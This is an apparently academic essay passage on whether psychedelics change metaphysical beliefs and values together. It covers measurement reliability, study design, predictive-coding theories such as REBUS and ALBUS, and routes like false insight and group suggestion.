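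Neither a floor effect nor low reliability explains the result for authoritarianism well. The patients' average score had room to fall. Low reliability makes an estimate of an average less precise but doesn't pull it towards zero, because random errors in people's answers mostly cancel out. This estimate was still fairly precise.

The small sample is a more serious problem, mainly because it makes the belief result very uncertain. If a larger trial doesn't reproduce the apparent dissociation, the reason may be that psilocybin hardly changes beliefs, rather than that this trial missed a change in politics.

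Even a confirmed dissociation would be narrow, because someone who comes to believe in a realm beyond the physical world has no obvious reason to change her mind about prison sentences. A better test would pair a belief with a value it might plausibly affect, such as whether insects are conscious and how much it matters if they suffer.

### How unreliable scores hide a correlation

Random errors distort correlations more than they distort averages. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. It is usually lower for changes than for the scores themselves, because subtracting someone's first score from their second removes whatever stayed the same about them but leaves the errors from both occasions.

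If the scores are equally reliable and equally spread out on both occasions, then:

reliability of change = (reliability of scores − r) ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the correlation between people's scores before and after. If a questionnaire has a respectable reliability of 0.8 and r is 0.6, the reliability of the change scores is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.5, so half the variation in those scores is error.

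Suppose that this is true of both the belief and the value questionnaire, and that real changes in belief and value correlate at 0.6. The researcher would expect to see:

observed correlation = 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3

A strong link between changes in belief and changes in value would look fairly weak in the data. In a group of 30, such as the psilocybin group in the escitalopram trial, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.60, so a researcher could not rule out that the two changes were unrelated.

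Changes in a score are measured less reliably when the score is very stable. Patients' authoritarianism scores before and after treatment correlated at about 0.86, so if the questionnaire's reliability is 0.9, the reliability of the changes is only about 0.29. The questionnaire's Cronbach's alpha was below 0.9, but alpha can understate reliability when statements cover different topics, and scores this stable must be fairly reliable. If reliability is 0.29 for political change and 0.5 for belief change, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would appear as about 0.23.

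The formula assumes that errors on the two questionnaires are independent, but they may not be. Someone in a good mood on the day of the follow-up, or who tends to choose extreme answers, may score higher on both. This would create a correlation even if people's beliefs and values had not changed.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have correlated change on a belief questionnaire with change on a value questionnaire in the same people. The closest is *Investigating the relationship between changes in metaphysical beliefs and death anxiety* (Moreton, Barr and Giese, 2024), the survey of 155 past users that Letheby cited as evidence about fear of death. All of them felt that a psychedelic experience had changed their attitudes or anxieties about death. They rated the 13 statements of the Metaphysical Beliefs Questionnaire and seven statements about fear of death,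 first as they remembered feeling in the three months before the experience and then for the three months after it. Fear of death is an emotion rather than a value, but it is related to caring because it reflects how strongly a fact moves someone.

On average, non-physicalist beliefs became stronger and fear of death declined, although only 81 people became less afraid, while 57 became more afraid and 17 stayed the same. But changes in belief and fear were mostly unrelated across individuals, much as in version 1 of the invented example. Average agreement rose significantly for only two of the 13 statements, one about a realm beyond the physical world and one about a principle beyond material explanation. Neither change correlated significantly with the change in fear. Only the change in agreement with panpsychism did, and weakly, though average agreement with it had not risen significantly.

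The survey could reliably detect correlations of about 0.22 or more. If both changes were measured with a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would have appeared as 0.2, so the survey could have missed a moderate link. But inaccurate recall may have produced some of the correlation with panpsychism. Someone who now finds comfort in the idea of a conscious universe may exaggerate how frightened she was before. Dolan (2024), in *Psychedelics may reduce death anxiety via panpsychism, study suggests*, quotes Moreton as saying that the link was weaker than the team had expected, and that beliefs explicitly about life after death might be more relevant.

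Other studies have correlated a change in belief or a change in value with something else. Timmermann and colleagues found that patients who moved away from physicalism after psilocybin also tended to agree more with statements about a unifying spiritual principle, but found no such link after escitalopram. This mostly compares a belief with a belief, and one of the five statements in their metaphysical score mentions a unifying principle. Kettner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between changes in nature relatedness and changes in well-being four weeks after a psychedelic experience. *Psychedelic unselfing* classes greater nature relatedness as a change in values, though the questionnaire measures a mixture of things, and well-being is not a belief.

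Several studies have linked the intensity of the trip to the size of the changes people report. Olteanu and Moreton (2025), in *Meaningful Psychedelic Experiences Predict Increased Moral Expansiveness*, asked people to recall a meaningful psychedelic experience. Those who reported a more mystical experience tended to report a larger increase in moral expansiveness, the range of beings they consider worthy of moral concern. Moreton, Barr and Giese found that more mystical experiences went with larger changes in non-physicalist beliefs and fear of death. In the King's trial, oceanic boundlessness (a blissful sense of unity) correlated with the changes reported at day 8, at 0.46 for spirituality and 0.45 for concern for others. By day 85 the correlations had fallen to 0.26 and 0.28.

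These results don't imply that spirituality and concern for others changed together in the same people. If two changes each correlate at 0.45 with a third measure, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1. The experience might have made some people more spiritual and different people more concerned for others. The study of fear of death shows that this is realistic, because the overall change in non-physicalist beliefs and the change in fear both correlated with mystical experience but not significantly with each other.

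Barr, Giese and Moreton (2025), in *A scoping review of the effects of serotonergic psychedelics on attitudes*, found a similar gap in research on attitudes to death. In many of the 31 studies they reviewed, researchers did not measure or report whether attitudes to death changed together with other lasting outcomes. One exception is a long-term follow-up of a 1962 experiment in which religious volunteers took psilocybin. Some participants said that changes in their metaphysical beliefs had altered their attitudes to death. Some reported becoming more politically involved because they feared death less and so felt more able to take risks. In these accounts belief, feeling and action changed together, but such recollections cannot show how common this is.

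### A study that could supply the missing figure

The missing study would measure a belief and a related value in the same people before and after psilocybin. It could measure the belief with Nayak and colleagues' ten questions about whether insects, plants and other things can have conscious experience. Cronbach's alpha was 0.87 for those questions but only 0.3 for the researchers' four general claims about mind and matter, unsurprisingly, since some of the claims contradict each other. Combining the four claims into one score would make a correlation with values very hard to detect.

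Calder, who studied twelve personal values before and after planned psychedelic use, notes that prospective data on values are limited. To measure values, researchers could use the questionnaire in *Moral expansiveness short form*, which asks how much moral concern people think strangers, animals, plants and others deserve. A questionnaire alone would not be enough to measure caring, so the study could also offer participants a chance to give part of their fee to an insect conservation charity, before the drug and again three months later.

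The sample size depends on what the study needs to show. Detecting an observed correlation of 0.3 with 80 per cent power takes about 85 people. That might be enough to show that the two changes go together after psilocybin, but not that psilocybin is the reason, since beliefs and values may also change together in people who take nothing. Detecting a difference between a correlation of 0.3 with psilocybin and 0 with a comparison treatment would take about 170 people in each group. If 15 per cent dropped out, the study would have to recruit about 200 per group, or 400 in total, compared with 89 in the King's trial.

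Researchers could reduce these numbers by giving each questionnaire twice before the drug and twice after it, a few days apart, and averaging each pair of scores. If the errors are independent, this would raise the reliability of the changes from 0.5 to about 0.67 and the expected correlation from 0.3 to 0.4. The minimum sample needed to detect it would fall from 85 people to about 47.

Using the same list of beings in both questionnaires would also help to separate real links from habits in how people answer. If a woman's ratings of consciousness and her moral concern both rise for insects but not for plants, a good mood or a tendency to give high ratings can't easily explain the pattern.

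Researchers with access to the data from the escitalopram trial could already make a first estimate, because the patients answered questions about metaphysics, politics and personality at the same two points. Correlating the changes would show whether the patients whose metaphysical beliefs changed most were also those whose political attitudes changed most. The estimate would be imprecise, and none of the questionnaires directly measures concern for others.

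## Relaxed priors as a shared cause of both changes

Psilocybin could change beliefs and values together by acting on something that both depend on. The best-known theory that could support this idea is REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"). In *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019) propose that psychedelics temporarily lower the brain's confidence in its expectations. REBUS is mainly a theory of perception, belief and therapy, so extending it to values requires a second theory, active inference, which treats preferences as a kind of expectation.

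### From the receptor to the belief

REBUS builds on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and adjusts when a prediction fails. Lower levels of the brain deal with things like edges and sounds, and higher levels with objects, other people and one's own character. Predictions travel down this hierarchy, and prediction errors, the differences between what a level predicted and what arrived, travel up. A prior is what the brain expects before new evidence arrives, and its precision is how confidently the brain holds it.

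Normally, a very precise prior that walls keep still stops small flickers in the visual signal from looking like movement. According to REBUS, a psychedelic changes this in four steps:

1. The drug activates serotonin 2A receptors, which are especially dense in high-level regions of the cortex. Many of them sit on large cells in its deeper layers that probably carry predictions.
2. These cells become more excitable and fire less in step with one another, so high-level priors lose precision.
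3. Prediction errors that those priors would have suppressed travel further up and have more influence. The wall seems to breathe, or a feeling that someone usually explains away starts to seem important.
4. As the drug wears off, the priors regain precision but may settle in a new place. Carhart-Harris and Friston compare this to annealing, in which a metalworker heats metal so that its structure can rearrange as it cools.

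"Belief" is used broadly here, covering both the expectation that walls keep still and the conviction that one is a failure, so relaxed priors need not change anyone's metaphysical views. But Carhart-Harris and Friston expect the most dramatic effects on abstract beliefs, partly because sensory input constrains them less. Beliefs about the ultimate nature of reality seem to be good candidates for such effects.

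### Weighing a prior against evidence

If the uncertainty in the prior and in the evidence both follow a bell curve, the best compromise is an average weighted by precision:

new estimate = (prior precision × prior mean + evidence precision × evidence) ÷ (prior precision + evidence precision)

Suppose a woman rates how much beetles feel, where 0 means nothing and 1 means a great deal. Her prior has a mean of 0 and a precision of 4. A beetle then strikes her as full of feeling, which counts as evidence of 1 with a precision of 1:

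(4 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.2

If psilocybin relaxes the precision of her prior to 1, the same experience moves her much further:

(1 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5

The formula also shows how the change could outlast the drug. Suppose her estimate stays at 0.5 and its precision returns to 4. If she looks at an ordinary beetle the next day and it seems to feel nothing (evidence of 0, precision 1), her estimate falls only to 0.4, because the new belief is now as hard to change as the old one was.

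The relaxed-priors account has more trouble explaining certainty. The precision of the new estimate is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the evidence, so it is 5 when she is sober and 2 under psilocybin. She should therefore change her estimate more under psilocybin but end up less sure of it, whereas people often describe what they learned on a trip as undeniable.

### Preferences as expectations

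Active inference extends predictive coding to action. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or close the window. The theory therefore treats a preference as a prior about what one will experience. *Hierarchical Active Inference* equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, which removes the need for a separate representation of value.

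*A formal model of interpersonal inference* shows how to turn ordinary utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is, into priors of this kind. With two outcomes, keeping £20 or giving it to a food bank, the formula is:

P(give) = e^(β × U(give)) ÷ (e^(β × U(give)) + e^(β × U(keep)))

U is the utility of an outcome, and β controls how strongly the prior favours outcomes with higher utility. If a man assigns a utility of 2 to keeping the money and 1 to giving it away, his prior for giving is 0.27 when β is 1. If psilocybin loosens preferences the way it loosens beliefs in the REBUS model, β might fall to 0.25, which would raise his prior for giving to 0.44.

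He now looks more generous because the difference between the outcomes matters less to him, though the utilities are still 2 and 1. If he had started out preferring to give, the same relaxation would have made him look meaner. Loosening all of someone's preferences this way would resemble the emptiness some people describe after a difficult trip more than the increased concern for others that volunteers reported in the King's trial.

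To acquire a lasting new value, he would need an experience that changed the preference itself while it was relaxed, and it isn't obvious what that experience would be. Watching a beetle can provide evidence about whether it feels pain, but it is harder to say what would count as evidence that one should care. Some preferences may also be impossible to revise. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* suggests that temporary goals can change, while preferences tied to survival, such as being full rather than starving, are probably hardwired. The same paper treats habits as priors over actions, so a man might start ringing his sister because an old habit of avoiding her has weakened, even though his beliefs and preferences haven't changed.

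### How the mathematics keeps the two apart

Active inference expresses both beliefs and preferences as probabilities but does not merge them. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* distinguishes priors about what the world is like from priors about goals. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* describes preferences as a separate distribution, which a designer can define over the agent's observations or its internal states.

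A hungry woman on a sofa puts her chance of eating soon at 0.05 if she stays there and 0.9 if she goes to the kitchen. Her preference, written as a prior, gives eating a probability of 0.95. She gets up because going to the kitchen brings her prediction closest to her preference. Remembering that the fridge is empty would then lower the 0.9 but not the 0.95, while catching a stomach bug would lower the 0.95 without changing her beliefs about the fridge. The theory needs separate probabilities for prediction and preference to describe someone who wants food but knows she is unlikely to get it.

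Whether psilocybin loosens both kinds of prior therefore depends on how the brain implements them. REBUS gives some reason to expect a broad effect, because the receptors psilocybin acts on are so common in high-level cortex. But the mathematics would work equally well if the drug relaxed beliefs about the world and left preferences alone.

Researchers disagree about whether preferences are predictions. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, point out that many theories explain action by combining beliefs about what is probable with desires for what is valuable. The two have opposite directions of fit, meaning that a belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas an unmet desire gives a person a reason to change the world. Yon and colleagues argue that a theory containing only predictions could leave important parts of thought and behaviour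 unexplained. The philosopher Andy Clark, by contrast, has defended the view that predictions can fill the role of desires.

Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, also considers the division unnecessary. He describes desire as an inference from how the agent's feelings are changing to how much confidence to place in particular courses of action. On this view, wanting coffee is partly confidence in a plan to get some. That confidence is still different from the estimated chance that the café is open. Even if Krupnik is right, one could change without the other, just as a forecaster can revise the chance of rain but not of frost.

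### Brain measures during and after the drug

Researchers cannot measure the precision of a prior directly from a brain scan, so they look for indirect signs. In the first-use study of 28 volunteers, Lyons and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and estimated its entropy, or irregularity, from how hard the signal was to compress. One and two hours after 25 mg of psilocybin, entropy was higher and alpha waves, a slow rhythm that REBUS associates with top-down expectations, were weaker. Neither changed after 1 mg. Higher entropy under the full dose also predicted a larger improvement in well-being a month later (correlation 0.66).

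Some brain recordings also fit REBUS. *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain* reports that psilocybin disrupted the coordination between brain regions more than three times as much as the stimulant methylphenidate did. The effect was strongest in the default mode network, which REBUS places at the top of the hierarchy. *Pivotal mental states* describes recordings in which DMT shifted travelling waves of brain activity from mostly top-down to mostly bottom-up. However, *Stroboscopic light stimulation as a controllable probe of the psilocybin state* reports that Stoliker and colleagues found no support for the bottom-up flow that REBUS assumes between visual and higher regions in scans of 20 people resting with their eyes closed after psilocybin.

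The evidence for the fourth step, resettling, is much weaker. Lyons and colleagues found few lasting changes in brain function a month after the full dose. Brain networks were less separate than at the start of the study, but not significantly less separate than they had been a month after the 1 mg dose. Water also diffused less readily along some nerve fibres between the prefrontal cortex and deeper regions, but the effect was not significant in a second method of analysis. Similar changes accompany learning, but also injury and ageing. Lyons and colleagues describe the whole study as exploratory.

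None of these measures identifies a particular belief or preference. Relaxed priors should produce an irregular signal, but vivid imagery might too. *Learning as the unifying mechanism of psychedelic action* notes that nobody yet knows whether the shift from top-down to bottom-up processing helps people learn.

### Tests of flexible thinking

If psilocybin loosens priors or makes them easier to revise, people might abandon a rule sooner once it stops working. Lyons and colleagues tested this with a task in which volunteers learn from feedback which feature of a picture matters, and then the relevant feature changes. The volunteers made fewer errors at that change a month after 25 mg than a month after 1 mg (p = 0.016). The test after 25 mg was their third time doing the task, so practice may have helped, although they had not improved significantly between the first and second attempts.

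The null result on a similar task in the King's trial may be compatible with this, because Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues counted all errors, not just those at the critical switch, and tested people after a week instead of a month. But volunteers in that trial already reported changed values at that one-week visit, so greater flexibility, at least as this task measures it, is unlikely to explain those reports.

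Liebnau, Betzler and Kerber (2025), in *Catalyst for change*, reviewed 15 psilocybin studies relevant to depression and concluded that the drug promotes cognitive flexibility in a supportive setting. Only one of those studies, which had 24 patients, seems to have included a rule-switching test. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues report that improvements in flexibility among depressed patients were unrelated to their recovery.

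Performance can get worse while the drug is active. Kanen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of lysergic acid diethylamide (LSD) on reinforcement learning in humans*, cite a study in which LSD impaired rule switching. REBUS can explain this because a rule is a high-level expectation and is hard to apply when it is loose. However, a theory that can explain both better and worse performance gains little support from either unless it predicts when each will occur.

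### Tests of learning and belief

Kanen and colleagues tested learning more directly. Nineteen volunteers received 75 micrograms of LSD in one session and a placebo in another, with the order balanced across volunteers. About five hours after the injection, they repeatedly chose between three pictures. The pictures led to a smiling face 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the time respectively, and otherwise to a frowning face. After 40 choices, the best and worst pictures swapped probabilities without warning.

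The team used a model in which people update the value they expect from a picture after every choice. In its simplest form:

new expected value = old expected value + learning rate × (outcome − old expected value)

If the old value is 0 and the outcome is 1, a learning rate of 0.2 gives a new value of 0.2 and a rate of 0.5 gives 0.5, as in the beetle example. The learning rate corresponds to the evidence's share of the total precision. LSD raised the learning rate, most clearly for rewards but also for punishments. It also weakened people's tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its result.

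Relaxed priors would speed up learning, but so would greater confidence in the evidence. If the woman's prior keeps its precision of 4 and the precision of the evidence rises to 4, her estimate also moves to 0.5. The findings also depend on the computational model, because LSD had no effect on simple counts of how often people stuck with a picture after a smile or a frown. Under LSD, but not placebo, the better people had learned the first pattern, the more they persisted with it after the swap, which is odd if LSD relaxes priors.

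This experiment is about belief, although it is described in terms of value. A picture's expected value depends on how likely it is to produce a smiling face, and the experiment did not test whether LSD changed how much people wanted to see one. Kanen and colleagues cite another type of task that comes closer to testing this, in which a reward loses its appeal and researchers check whether people stop working for it. LSD did not impair performance on that task.

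Carhart-Harris and Friston mention a study in which people on psilocybin rejected fewer unfair offers of money. The result could reflect a change in value, if fairness mattered less to them, or a change in belief, if they thought better of whoever made the offer. MDMA, unlike psilocybin, also made people more generous.

Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025), in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, measured confidence in beliefs directly. Eleven volunteers identified positive and negative beliefs they held about themselves and another person. They rated their confidence in each belief before taking 25 mg of psilocybin, then again four hours and four weeks afterwards. The table shows average confidence out of 100, with an asterisk marking a significant change from before the dose.

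| Belief | Before | 4 hours after | 4 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, about oneself | 72 | 57 | 50* |
| Positive, about oneself | 84 | 76 | 89* |
| Negative, about another person | 78 | 69 | 79 |
| Positive, about another person | 97 | 97 | 93 |

REBUS predicts a fall in confidence while the drug is active. Confidence fell in three of the four kinds of belief, but none of these changes was significant. The study had only 11 people, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and the peak of the experience had usually passed by four hours.

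At four weeks, people were less confident in their negative beliefs about themselves and more confident in their positive ones. Those whose confidence in negative self-beliefs had dropped most at four hours also tended to report the largest gains in well-being at four weeks (correlation 0.82, 95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 0.95). This may be the closest there is to evidence that loosening a belief changes how someone feels. But a general lift in mood could produce the same pattern, since people who feel better are probably also less convinced that they are a burden to everyone.

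### Strengthened beliefs

Relaxation does not easily explain why the volunteers became surer of their positive beliefs. Safron, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *On the varieties of conscious experiences*, argue that psychedelics can also strengthen beliefs. In their ALBUS ("altered beliefs under psychedelics") model, low to moderate doses mostly strengthen priors, while higher doses strengthen some and relax others. Moderate stimulation of the deep cells may help them fire together, and only very strong stimulation disrupts them. The drug may also activate inhibitory cells that suppress prediction errors, which would protect the strengthened priors from contrary evidence.

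In the formula, strengthening a prior is the reverse of relaxing it. If the precision of the woman's prior rises from 4 to 9, the beetle moves her estimate to only 0.1.

Safron and colleagues base much of their case on hallucinations. People on psychedelics see faces in random patterns, as if their expectations had overridden sensory input. If the drugs only weakened priors and let in more sensory information, people should see the world more accurately. REBUS can partly explain the hallucinations, because the brain might misread stray signals that a high-level prior would normally have explained away. The feeling of certainty is harder for REBUS to explain, but it would be expected if a new idea arrived with high precision.

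Some of the evidence on beliefs fits a combination of the two effects, in which old convictions may have weakened while new ones grew firmer. Timmermann and colleagues saw signs that belief in panpsychism and some forms of dualism had strengthened after a ceremony, alongside the shift away from materialism.

Safron and colleagues suggest that strengthened priors may lead people in psychedelic therapy to feel their existing priorities more intensely. A father who has always loved his children might start leaving work earlier without having acquired any new value. In the £20 example, raising β from 1 to 2 would lower the man's prior for giving from 0.27 to 0.12. He would become more attached to his money because he already preferred to keep it.

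The weakness of ALBUS is that almost any result could fit it, because it allows the balance of strengthening and relaxing to vary with the drug, the dose, the part of the brain, the person and the surroundings. Its predictions about dose are more testable, but Safron and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary data are lacking. Value ratings in the King's trial were similar after 10 mg and 25 mg, which does not suggest opposite effects at the two doses, but the trial did not measure how confidently people held their beliefs.

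### Why relaxation predicts no direction

Relaxing a prior makes it easier to change, but doesn't determine the direction of the change. If the woman's experience had been evidence of −1 instead of 1, her estimate would have moved to −0.5. If it had matched her prior, her estimate would not have moved. REBUS alone therefore can't explain why people tend to move away from physicalism rather than towards it, or why they report more concern for others rather than less.

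The direction of the change has to come from what reaches the person while their priors are relaxed. Carhart-Harris and Friston say that revising harmful beliefs takes the right intention, care and context. *Computational spirits* criticizes the relaxation account for not explaining why visions follow local beliefs so closely. *Synthetic surprise as the foundation of the psychedelic experience* says that REBUS does not easily explain people's heightened suggestibility.

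A shared cause can make changes in belief and value correlate in size but not in direction, so researchers looking for one should also compare the sizes of the changes. Suppose psilocybin strongly relaxes the priors of four people and barely relaxes those of four others. In the first group, each person's beliefs and values both shift by 5 points, and each person has a different combination of up and down. In the second group, the same four combinations occur with shifts of 1 point. Across all eight people, the correlation between belief change and value change is 0, even though relaxation caused both, while the correlation between the sizes of the changes, ignoring direction, is 1.

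A study of joint change should therefore report both correlations. Careless answers can produce large changes in both belief and value without any drug, and the study's comparison group would help show how much of the second correlation comes from them.

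## Insight, feeling and suggestion as routes to joint change

If psychedelics loosen beliefs and values, something else must still determine which way those beliefs and values change. A new belief, a powerful feeling or the influence of other people might do this. The drug could also change belief and value separately, as wine can worsen someone's aim and make them more affectionate without either effect causing the other. The table sets out these four routes.

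| Route | Causal chain | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief first | The experience produces a new belief, which gives an old concern a new object | Values change only in people who already have the relevant concern, and change back if they give up the belief |
| Feeling first | The drug produces a feeling of meaning or unity, which people treat as evidence about reality and which also makes things matter more to them | Ideas that come to mind during the strongest feelings gain the most |
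| Suggestion | The drug makes people easier to influence, and those around them supply both beliefs and values | Different groups produce different changes |
| Separate effects | The drug changes belief through one mechanism and value through another | Blocking one change can leave the other intact |

### A new belief and an old concern

Suppose a woman who hates to see anything suffer takes ayahuasca and comes to believe that trees are conscious. She then joins a campaign against felling them. On a questionnaire about moral concern for plants, her score would go up. But she may still care about exactly what she cared about before, which is anything that can suffer. A simple formula separates the two:

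weight given to a tree = probability that it is conscious × concern for conscious beings

If her concern for conscious beings is 10 and the probability she assigns rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the weight rises from 1 to 4. Her neighbour has no such concern, so for him the weight stays at 0 however sure he becomes. A study could therefore find a weak average link between belief change and value change even if the link is strong among people like her.

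Philosophers discuss a similar chain from belief to feeling. Caporuscio (2022), in *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, describes the "comforting delusion objection" to psychedelic therapy, which is that the drugs help people only by giving them comforting beliefs, such as belief in a divine consciousness. The survey of past users' fear of death counts against this as a general explanation, because changes in belief and changes in fear were mostly unrelated. A change in belief also doesn't easily explain why one interviewee saw no point in showering, because she presumably already knew that everyone dies.

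### Feelings that people treat as evidence

LSD can make things feel important that did not before. Preller, Herdener and colleagues (2017) studied this with music in *The fabric of meaning and subjective effects in LSD-induced states*. According to IBTimes UK, 22 people took a placebo, LSD, and LSD with ketanserin, a drug that blocks the serotonin 2A receptor. They rated how meaningful they found a series of songs, some of which they had described beforehand as meaningful. On LSD, they were more likely than on placebo to find meaning in songs they had previously considered meaningless. Ketanserin suppressed this effect and fully blocked LSD's general subjective effects.

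In its account of the research, the University of Zurich suggests that the 2A receptor generates new meaning and that the dopamine system may regulate how relevant people find things they already consider important. If so, a psychedelic could make new things matter to someone without making her care more about her family or her work.

Feeling that a song is meaningful can lead to a belief about the universe only if the person treats the feeling as a sign of truth. People have some reason to do this in everyday life. *The Aha! Glow* describes consistent evidence from anagrams, magic tricks and other puzzles that people are more often right when a solution arrives with a sudden feeling of insight. The feeling can therefore serve as a shortcut for deciding which ideas to trust.

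The shortcut fails when the feeling has some other source. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, showed people 15 unprovable claims about the world. For some participants, the researchers had scrambled the last word, as in "Free will is a powerful oinliusl". Participants had 15 seconds to work out the word before they saw the whole claim. They then rated its truth from 1 to 12 and said whether they had felt an "aha" moment. In two samples of 1,500 people, ratings averaged 0.8 to 0.9 points higher when participants reported an "aha" moment.

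In a second experiment, the team randomly varied when people solved the anagram. Claims received an average rating of 6.94 when the anagram was part of the claim, but 5.98 when people solved it on its own and waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. Solving a puzzle inside a claim seems to make the claim more believable, at least for a few seconds.

The evidence about the feeling itself is weaker, because participants were not randomly assigned to have aha moments. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion might guess the word sooner and feel a stronger aha. With the delay, aha moments were no longer associated with higher ratings. Prior agreement also predicts this result, because participants in that condition solved the anagram without seeing the claim, so agreeing with it could not have helped them.

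In 2024, McGovern and colleagues applied the same idea to psychedelics in a theory of false insights. In their account, an old conviction loosens, a new idea comes to mind, and a strong feeling of insight makes the new idea seem certain. This may solve a problem for the relaxed-priors account, which predicts that people will end a trip less sure of what they have learned. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a feeling of insight may signal how much confidence to place in a new idea. If a drug produces the feeling by itself, people could become very confident on poor evidence. *The Relationship Between Psychedelic Use and Positive Adult Development in Emerging Adulthood* cites McGovern and colleagues' warning that any insight may seem profound during the experience and later prove false.

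*Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand. During a session, she might suddenly feel sure that her late mother had burned her with a cigarette when she was a baby. She can't check this, but if she believes it, she may stop grieving for her mother or become angry with her. The feeling would change her belief, and the belief would then change how she felt about her mother, so one person can follow two of the routes in turn.

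Psychologists can also produce false insights without drugs. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes experiments in which participants saw words on a theme, then solved anagrams that resembled a related word but spelled something else. Many had an aha moment at the wrong answer. These false insights felt weaker than true ones, so the strength of the feeling was still some indication of whether the answer was right, though nobody knows whether this is also true on LSD.

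If psychedelics taught people to trust such feelings in general, regular users should rely more on intuition. Lebedev, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Alternative beliefs in psychedelic drug users*, surveyed 392 people, mostly in Sweden, 233 of whom had taken a psychedelic. Psychedelic use was associated with stronger agreement with statements such as the claim that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions, but users were no more likely to favour intuition over evidence. The survey was done at a single time, so it cannot show what the drugs changed. The results are also consistent with a narrower effect, in which someone who normally insists on evidence makes an exception for one overwhelming experience.

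### A weaker focus on the self

Strong feelings might also change values without first changing a belief. Letheby and another philosopher, Philip Gerrans, argue that the brain uses its model of the self to control what a person attends to, and that psychedelics loosen this control. Juuso Kähönen develops a related idea in *Psychedelic unselfing*. He takes the term from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that anxious self-concern stops people from seeing what is in front of them. Kähönen argues that psychedelics can reduce the importance people automatically give to their own affairs, which frees their attention for other people and things.

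A man might be so worried about a promotion that he hasn't noticed how unhappy his daughter is. After a psilocybin session, he worries less, notices her unhappiness, and starts coming home earlier. One shift in attention explains both his new knowledge and his change in behavior. It is hard to say whether he now cares more about his daughter or always cared this much but was distracted.

Kähönen notes that most of the value changes researchers have reported are towards what the psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls self-transcendent values, which cover concern for one's own group and for humanity, nature and other sentient beings. He also cites a businessman who said LSD had given him a feeling for art, literature and philosophy, and who thanked Albert Hofmann for creating it. But many of the studies Kähönen reviews are interviews or surveys of past users, and the better-controlled evidence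 for lasting value change is modest. He expects unselfing to change values only after some experiences and in some settings.

Argyri and colleagues offer some support. They collected written accounts from 90 participants and asked them to recall how much awe they had felt during their most transformative trip. Participants also chose between pairs of more or less overlapping circles to show how connected they now felt to other people, to other living things and to the world. Those who recalled more vastness and connectedness during the trip chose circles with more overlap. However, remembering a feeling of connection to everything is nearly the same as reporting connectedness with the circles.

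Unselfing doesn't fully explain the direction of value change either, because it doesn't determine where attention goes once it leaves the self. A soldier can forget himself entirely in devotion to his unit and still despise the enemy. Schwartz's category includes both loyalty to one's own group and concern for all humanity. A drug that weakened self-concern might strengthen one much more than the other, and which one could depend on who is in the room.

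### Suggestion and the passing on of beliefs

Few experiments have tested directly whether LSD makes people more suggestible. *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and "Entactogens"* found only two. In the first, by Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2015), ten volunteers received 40 to 80 micrograms by injection. LSD raised their scores on the Creative Imagination Scale but not on a test of mental imagery. *Validation of the German Version of the Creative Imagination Scale* describes the scale as ten suggestions, for example that one's arm is getting heavy or that time is distorted. Someone who scores high readily imagines such sensations but won't necessarily adopt a therapist's views about God.

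The second experiment measured something closer to belief. After 100 micrograms of LSD, people adjusted their opinions more towards those of a reference group, but only when the group's opinions were already fairly close to their own. If this applies to metaphysical beliefs, a psychedelic might make a vaguely spiritual person more spiritual in the company of a vaguely spiritual group, but it would not easily turn a committed atheist into a believer.

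In *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* (2021), the anthropologist David Dupuis describes how beliefs pass to newcomers at Takiwasi, a centre in the Peruvian Amazon that combines ayahuasca with Catholic practices such as exorcism. He did 18 months of fieldwork there. Visitors come for two-week seminars in groups of about 15. They hear lectures about invisible spirits that cause illness, drink ayahuasca together at night, and describe their experiences to the group the next day while the leaders comment.

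One visitor, a young Frenchman whom Dupuis calls Adrien, reported feeling cold, thirsty and afraid, and seeing the centre's director as a devilish figure. The director told him these were signs of a parasitic spirit that wanted to avoid discovery. Adrien was sceptical and suspected the diagnosis was good for business. The director encouraged him to look for himself at the next ceremony. There Adrien saw faces leaving his body and concluded that he had picked up spirits while taking magic mushrooms years earlier. By the end of the seminar, he dismissed his earlier doubts as the work of his demons.

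Dupuis calls this experiential verification. The leaders asked visitors to test a claim rather than demanding belief, so doubt gave visitors a reason to keep taking part. But the test was poor, because a man who drinks ayahuasca after being told he has a demon may well see one whether or not demons exist, and strong feelings during the ceremony can then make the vision convincing.

Adrien also decided to stop using mind-altering plants on his own and avoided making a hand gesture that he thought could let spirits in. Neither decision requires a new value. He presumably already cared about his health when he arrived, and the group led him to believe that these things could harm him. Behaviour could also change before belief did. Another visitor, who described himself as not really religious, went to Mass partly in case the stories about demons were true.

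Many visitors never came to share the centre's beliefs, and some told Dupuis they would never return. He also had no comparison group that went through the same fortnight without ayahuasca, so the lectures, dietary rules and group discussions alone might have persuaded some people. Still, belief in parasitic demons is quite different from the panpsychism common among other users. This difference fits the view that surroundings help determine which beliefs people adopt.

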